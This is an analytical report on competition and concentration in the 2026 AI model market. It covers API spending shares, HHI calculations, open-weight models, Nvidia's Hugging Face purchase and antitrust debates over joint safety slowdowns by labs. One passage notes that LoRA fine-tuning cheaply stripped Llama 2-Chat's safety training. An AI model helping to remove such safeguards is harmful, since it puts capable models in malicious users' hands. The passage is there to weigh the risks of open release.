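The $5.6 million was the price of one training run. DeepSeek's technical report excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure, which also leaves out salaries. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that had published the Google memo, estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek used those servers for more than V3, but a newcomer with only $5.6 million could not have developed the model.

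V3's cost was also closer to the existing trend than it seemed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter chip controls, but his claim is plausible. At Epoch AI's sixfold yearly saving, a $30 million training run would cost about $5 million one year later.

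A lab that follows the leader also saves money in other ways. It knows the goal is reachable, it can read what others have published, and it doesn't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments. It can also train on answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using.

Cheap imitation therefore shortens the time a leader has to earn its money back, without making the frontier cheaper to reach. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model and earns $200 million a month from it, after running costs, until an equally good free model wipes out its margin. The lab breaks even if its lead lasts five months and loses $400 million if it lasts three. Customers gain when rivals catch up quickly, but fewer labs may be willing to pay for the next advance.

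Open-weight models have stayed fairly close behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. They are some months behind the closed models on sale and further behind the models that the leading labs have not released.

### Where businesses spend their money

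The most quoted market shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). It estimates that in September 2026 Anthropic received 55% of businesses' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for Menlo between 8 and 26 September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). The respondents oversaw just over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of Menlo's $177 billion estimate of all business spending on using AI. Menlo extrapolated the rest with the help of other data.

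Menlo has published similar estimates since 2023. Willison (2024) quotes the first two in the table below, and BigDATAwire reported the mid-2025 ones. The earlier figures describe market share or usage and the last two describe API spending, so small changes between rows may mean little.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | not given |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | not given |
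| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

Open-weight models made up 19% of the tokens that businesses used in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Their share of spending is lower than their share of tokens because they are cheaper, at an average of $0.13 per million tokens compared with $0.70 for closed models. Multiplying each price by its share of tokens gives 2.5 for open models (19 × 0.13) and 56.7 for closed ones (81 × 0.70), so open models should receive about 4% of spending, as Menlo found.

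The price of open models had fallen from $0.45, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), while their usage rose 22.5 times. Together these changes imply that spending on open models rose more than sixfold. Spending on closed models rose faster.

Other data also show the gap between use and revenue. Nagle and Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and found that closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. But by 1 November 2026, Chinese models, most of them open, had handled more tokens there than US models for 27 weeks in a row, according to 吕 (2026), in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*. OpenRouter's customers compare models and switch easily, so they don't represent large companies well. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter.

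At Vercel, a software company that runs a similar gateway, Anthropic accounted for 65.1% of spending but only 30% of tokens in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. This means Anthropic's average price per token was about 4.4 times the average for all other providers combined. DeepSeek had just passed Google to become second by token volume.

Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see what its US customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A business can pay more than one supplier and counts once for each, however much it spends, which is one reason Anthropic's lead is so much smaller here than in Menlo's survey. Just 1% of the businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic receive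 from Ramp's customers, so a few big customers could change the spending shares by switching.

Early in 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, unlike Menlo, found OpenAI in the lead, with about 56% of large companies' spending on AI models (a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). The companies expected OpenAI's share to be 53% over the year, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each (The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*). Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's survey ranked first a company it had invested in. The surveys also covered different customers at different times, and Menlo's shares are for APIs alone.

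Among consumers, Anthropic trails both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once in the month, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. For Menlo's three named companies, the calculation is

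2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067

The remaining suppliers had 12% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Even if one firm held the entire remainder, it would add only 144 points to the HHI in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number fell from about 3.6 to 2.5.

In the US, the FTC and the Justice Department call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. That threshold comes from their 2023 merger guidelines, which they decided in February 2025 to keep using. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set it at 2,500, and the market was above that too in both years. The shares that Andreessen Horowitz's respondents expected for 2026 give an HHI of 3,457, so the finding doesn't depend on Menlo's ranking.

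Authorities use the threshold to judge mergers. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 in a highly concentrated market, but no firm breaks the law merely by having a large share. The index also measures concentration at only one point in time, and shares have changed quickly. OpenAI held half of Menlo's market in 2023, but two years later it was behind Anthropic. Google lost more than half its share in the year to September 2026. If API spending grew as fast as Menlo's total for business AI, which rose 5.4 times, Google's API sales still more than doubled.

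In a market growing that fast, a supplier can overtake another by winning new work, even if existing customers don't switch. Only 11% of teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed supplier in the past year, even though market shares were shifting quickly. When growth slows, that reluctance to switch could make it much harder to displace the leader.

Analysts disagree about what to count as the market. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares estimates that range from $37 billion for US businesses (Menlo Ventures, 2025) to $1.478 trillion from the research company Gartner, a 40-fold difference. Menlo's total excludes chips and payments for running models, so a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own chips may hardly show up in spending data. Counting consumer apps would make Google look much bigger.

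### The industry's case that competition works

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, thinks competition is working. Its report *Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics wrote, argues that prices are falling fast, leaders keep being overtaken, and start-ups capture most new revenue from applications. It recommends staying vigilant rather than imposing broad regulation in advance.

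Prices are falling: Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in one month. But a price war can come before weaker firms are forced out of the market. Anthropic also gained share while charging far more than others, so low prices elsewhere have not stopped customers from paying extra for the strongest models.

The leaders have also changed, but they still come from the same small group. The three largest companies in Menlo's data held a combined 88% of API spending in 2025 and 95% in 2026. SpaceXAI is better evidence for CCIA's position, since the share of Ramp's customers paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone. Kharazian expects it to put pressure on prices, but also says it has an "immense compute advantage", which most newcomers won't have.

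The claim about start-ups depends on whether AI labs count as start-ups. In coding, the largest application market, Menlo estimates that companies founded on AI have 96% of spending. But $24 billion of the $34 billion goes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Independent coding companies still grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion, but they compete with the firms that supply many of their models, and grouping the labs with the start-ups hides this vertical integration.

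### What open-weight competition depends on

Open-weight models limit what closed labs can charge for work that open models can also do. But few companies make good ones. Menlo estimates that Chinese models receive 89% of US business spending on open models, with 61% going to Kimi, 15% to DeepSeek and 11% to Zhipu's GLM. Meta's Llama, the leading Western model, has 7%. With Alibaba's Qwen at 3%, these shares give an HHI of about 4,125, slightly higher than for the API market as a whole.

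A large market share is weaker evidence of market power for an open-weight model such as Kimi, because any hosting company can run it and compete on price. Some of the revenue also stays in the US, because US companies can host Chinese models. Cursor, for example, uses the US company Fireworks to run its model, which is built on a Chinese one. But hosts can only offer models whose weights have been released, and no lab has to release the weights of its next model.

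Chinese labs also need chips, and they have been renting Nvidia's in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely. Closed labs could then charge high prices for longer before a free model caught up.

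Most developers get open models from one website, Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users and hosts over 3 million models. In September 2026, Nvidia, whose chips most labs train on, announced that it had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion. Nvidia profits when more companies run AI, whoever made the model, so it has good reason to keep open models plentiful, and just as much reason to make the ones that run best on its own chips easiest to find.

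Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia would still learn which models and datasets are becoming popular. The Next Web (2026) suggests testing the promise by checking whether tools for competing chips remain as easy to publish and find as they are now.

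The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. By 29 October the department had not announced a second request, the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review, as 方 (2026) notes in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

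The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials want to know whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. Nvidia's deal with Groq was a $20 billion reverse acqui-hire, and the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured it that way to avoid a merger review. Nvidia could be fined. It is unlikely to have to undo the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. France's competition authority is investigating Nvidia separately and said in July 2026 that its investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc (2026), in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

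In Europe, it is unsettled whether authorities may review such deals when the start-up has little revenue. Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps companies use their AI chips more efficiently, fell below the revenue thresholds for review in both the EU and Italy. Italy used a law that lets it call in small deals that may threaten competition, then referred the purchase to the European Commission. The Commission found no competition concerns and cleared the purchase in December 2024.

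Nvidia still sued. In *Case T-15/25*, it argues that the Commission could not accept a referral based on such loosely defined powers, and that Italy asked too late (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). It relies on Illumina v Commission, a 2024 judgment in which the EU's highest court stopped the Commission from accepting referrals of deals that national authorities had no power to review. Italy did have that power, and at a hearing in March 2026 the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged its use in the Italian courts, according to *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026).

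The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. Nvidia keeps Run:ai whatever the outcome, but a win for the company could limit the Commission's power to review later deals. Nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are due to get them, according to MLex. If the Commission cannot accept referrals from these countries, each of them would have to review a small AI deal on its own, and countries without such powers could not review it.

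## The dispute over concentration, safety and antitrust exemptions in 2026

Who may review an AI deal matters only if concentration does harm. The most familiar harm is high prices. High AI prices can also hurt people who never buy AI, because businesses use it in place of workers.

### What a monopoly supplier could charge

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that imports all its AI from one company. Both economists have served as chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. Businesses in the model pay the company a fixed access fee to use its AI at all, plus a usage fee for each unit they produce with it.

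The supplier can't charge whatever it likes, since a business can still produce the old way, with more workers. The highest usage fee that businesses will accept is

p = m × (K / (K + A))^(1/(σ − 1)) − w

where m is the cost of producing a unit without AI, w is the cost of the skilled labour that a unit still needs with AI, A is the access fee, K is a business's other fixed cost, and σ measures how readily consumers switch between competing products. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. A monopolist typically does best by charging right up to it.

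Suppose that m is $10, w is $4, K is $100 and σ is 3, and that wages don't change. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $6 a unit. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $1, the supplier can add an access fee of up to $300 before businesses give up AI. The cap moves profit from the usage fee, which raises the cost of every unit, to the access fee, which drives businesses out. Each business's fixed costs quadruple to $400, so the same consumer spending supports only a quarter as many businesses. Athey and Scott Morton therefore argue for regulating both fees.

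They also show how monopoly can harm displaced workers twice. When an industry adopts AI, its unskilled workers move to the rest of the economy, where their numbers push wages down. This can happen even if AI is cheap. If a monopoly then raises the price of AI, goods become more expensive and the workers' lower wages buy even less. A modest price rise doesn't lead businesses to hire people again, because in the model a business either adopts AI or doesn't.

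The result depends on there being only one supplier. If a business can switch to another AI model or download an open one, it has a much better alternative to paying the fee than going back to the old way of working. Athey and Scott Morton also assume that all the supplier's profits go abroad. This fits a small importing country better than the United States, though they think it approximates any country where few people share in the profits. They have no data on displaced workers, and they accept that limiting profits too strictly could discourage investment in new AI models.

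### Infrastructure and political power

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group in Washington, campaign for stronger competition law and worry more about power than prices. AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025) and Open Markets' *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) argue that companies that control the data centres, the models and the main routes to users can set terms for everyone who depends on them, including newspapers, hospitals and governments. A government that runs its services on a company's cloud may hesitate to regulate that company, and monopoly profits pay for lobbying.

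The two groups want governments to break up this control as well as police its use. Their proposals include separating cloud companies from AI development, requiring clouds to serve all customers on equal terms, and stopping partnerships that work like mergers.

Separation would have ruled out the partnerships that the FTC studied, whose money helped OpenAI and Anthropic reach the frontier. Equal-terms rules also need a regulator that can judge a fair price for scarce chips. The contracts do show cloud companies gaining influence over labs, but the political claim that this leads to control over society is much harder to test. Governments can still overrule a lab. In 2026 the US government put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls for 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

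### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some people who worry about AI accidents think that having few developers would be an advantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) made the argument precise in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models teams competing to build a transformative AI first.

Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Teams also want different things. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

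If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level no higher than its lead divided by enmity. Above that limit, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Adding teams shrinks the expected lead, so the winner is less careful. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 2, enmity is 1, and the leader is as careful as this limit allows, the probability of disaster is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

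These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for real labs. An extra team can even reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing, because the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions and still win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger, so more openness between labs does not necessarily help. The model leaves out regulators, customers who would avoid an unsafe product, and what the winner does with its power.

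The evidence is better on the risks of open release. Korinek and Vipra value the competition that open models bring but warn that malicious users can also run them, a risk that grows with the models' capabilities. Developers can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. According to Just Security, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Defenders therefore have less time to fix weaknesses before models that can find them are openly available.

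Concentration brings risks of its own. If most businesses use one model, they share its flaws, and they all lose service when its supplier goes down. Other software has had similar failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The export controls on Mythos and Fable illustrate both an advantage and a risk of concentration. A government can act quickly against a single closed supplier, but a government with worse motives could do the same, and an outage could cut off service just as quickly.

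Outside scrutiny of a closed model also depends on the developer's permission, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Anyone can study an open-weight model's parameters, although that doesn't reveal how the developer trained it. The largest fear is that a few companies with very powerful AI would answer to nobody. This is a forecast without comparable evidence, and the damage might be hard to undo by the time anyone could test it.

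### What labs may already agree on

Labs could also reduce racing by cooperating, without any of them leaving the market. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that delays its own model without agreeing with others to do so does not violate Section 1. Labs may also jointly lobby Congress for rules that would slow them all down, because US courts protect petitioning the government.

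Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps. Under this rule, labs can usually share reports of a security flaw or use a common method to test whether a model helps to build biological weapons, provided each lab decides for itself what to do with the test result.

If the labs instead agree that nobody will release a model until everyone has passed the test, they have limited what customers can buy. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and restrictions on output, as illegal per se, meaning the companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. It is uncertain whether a joint delay for safety falls in this category. Even if courts apply the rule of reason instead, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competitive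 bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Antitrust authorities have challenged similar agreements among carmakers. In 1969 the Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement among AI labs to hold back a risky product would also stop rivals from competing on technology, although the carmakers were holding back a safeguard.

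Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion in advance, though an answer often takes months. In late 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Just Security, he testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese labs. The labs have an interest in describing the law as an obstacle, but in-house lawyers can tell researchers to stay silent even when the law doesn't clearly prohibit a discussion.

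### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress was considering antitrust exemptions before the September dispute. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. It contains two exemptions. The first covers sharing information or assistance to deal with listed security risks, including theft by hostile states, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of control over AI. The second lets companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing.

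The companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and that any part of the action with another purpose was insubstantial. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement would probably increase security risks overall.

| Conduct | US law in 2026 | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model | Lawful | No change |
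| Labs share reports of security threats | Usually lawful | Exempt if security is the exclusive purpose |
| Labs develop a common safety test | Usually lawful | Exempt if it addresses a listed risk |
| Labs agree to delay models | Possibly illegal per se | Exempt after notice, if safety is the exclusive purpose |
| Labs fix prices | Illegal | Illegal |

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and states that it explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. But in the bill, that prohibition limits only the exemption for sharing information. The exemption for joint delays relies instead on the purpose test, which would probably rule out open price-fixing but gives less protection against a delay that serves both safety and profit.

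The joint-delay exemption has other gaps. The companies must give notice but don't need approval, the bill sets no end date, and the public cannot see the notice. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also required notice to the FTC. It withheld protection if either agency found that the companies were unreasonably acting against competition, a condition that the Senate bill dropped.

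Supporters of the Senate bill include Google, several trade associations and AI safety groups. Semafor reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### Amodei's request and the subscribers' lawsuit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for labs to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that commercial incentives could worsen the risks of AI. He invited labs to let independent evaluators work inside their offices, and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss certain safety issues. The government would need to permit these talks but not take part in them.

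Sam Altman agreed almost at once that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that Amodei was right. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

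On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek an injunction and triple damages for a class of customers. They claim the slowdown harms paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

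*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as acceptance, and the waiver request as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they have had to allege facts that suggest one, because rivals may act alike for their own reasons. Altman's first promise was to give evaluators desks, which does not limit output. Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the labs discussed in those weeks. Damages will also be difficult to calculate, because nobody knows how good the models would have been without an agreement.

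A US antitrust waiver would not exempt companies from EU competition law. Constantin points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors applies to sustainability standards.

### For and against an exemption

Amodei's critics noted that his own company stood to gain from what he was asking for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly at the request of the leading company, which would stay ahead if every lab slowed down equally.

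A slowdown could either open the market or enrich the companies already in it. In the earlier hypothetical, labs together earn $60 billion a year after running costs, and each spends $10 billion on development. If the labs agreed to halve that spending, the market could support twelve labs instead of six. But if nobody new entered, the original six would share $30 billion a year in profit. So the effect depends on whether newcomers can still get chips and customers, and on whether the agreement binds them too.

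Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's proposal to let the federal government block models that fail safety tests would shut out open competitors. Amodei answered similar criticism in August by saying that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down (Fortune, 2026). The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

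Hanley and Rao (2026), of the Open Markets Institute, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They propose a structure for safety talks that labs could use until the federal government takes the lead. On this view, labs can already discuss safety, so an exemption would be useful mainly for things that competitors should not do together.

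That suspicion has some historical support. In the 1980s, steel companies packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to keep plastic conduit, a competing product, out of its electrical code. They lost the resulting antitrust case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, in the Supreme Court in 1988. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise warned that industries have long justified anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

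The Chamber, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts for their views and published the answers on 17 November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, which is easier to change than a statute. One preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance. The Chamber did not publish a count of the answers or name the people it quoted, so the answers are useful as a collection of arguments but are poor evidence of what the profession thinks.

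The best reply to Hanley and Rao is that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so customers and state authorities could still sue. An article in *Just Security* made this point before theirs appeared, and *Buist* has since shown that the threat is real. There is also a precedent for legislation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained cautious, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. The *Just Security* article is not neutral, since its writers' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors.

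Their reply is convincing for threat reports and safety research, where secrecy helps only attackers and the harm to competition is small. It is less convincing for joint delays, because the 2015 law covered sharing information and assistance and did not let competitors hold back products together. The voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which the government used for medical supplies in the pandemic, are a more closely supervised model for that kind of coordination. Officials sponsor each agreement, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive version would achieve its purpose.

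Amodei's proposals have since moved toward legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for a law. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If Congress set such a limit, labs would not need to agree on one among themselves, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The leading labs would still have strong reasons to lobby over how strict the limit is and which competitors it covers.
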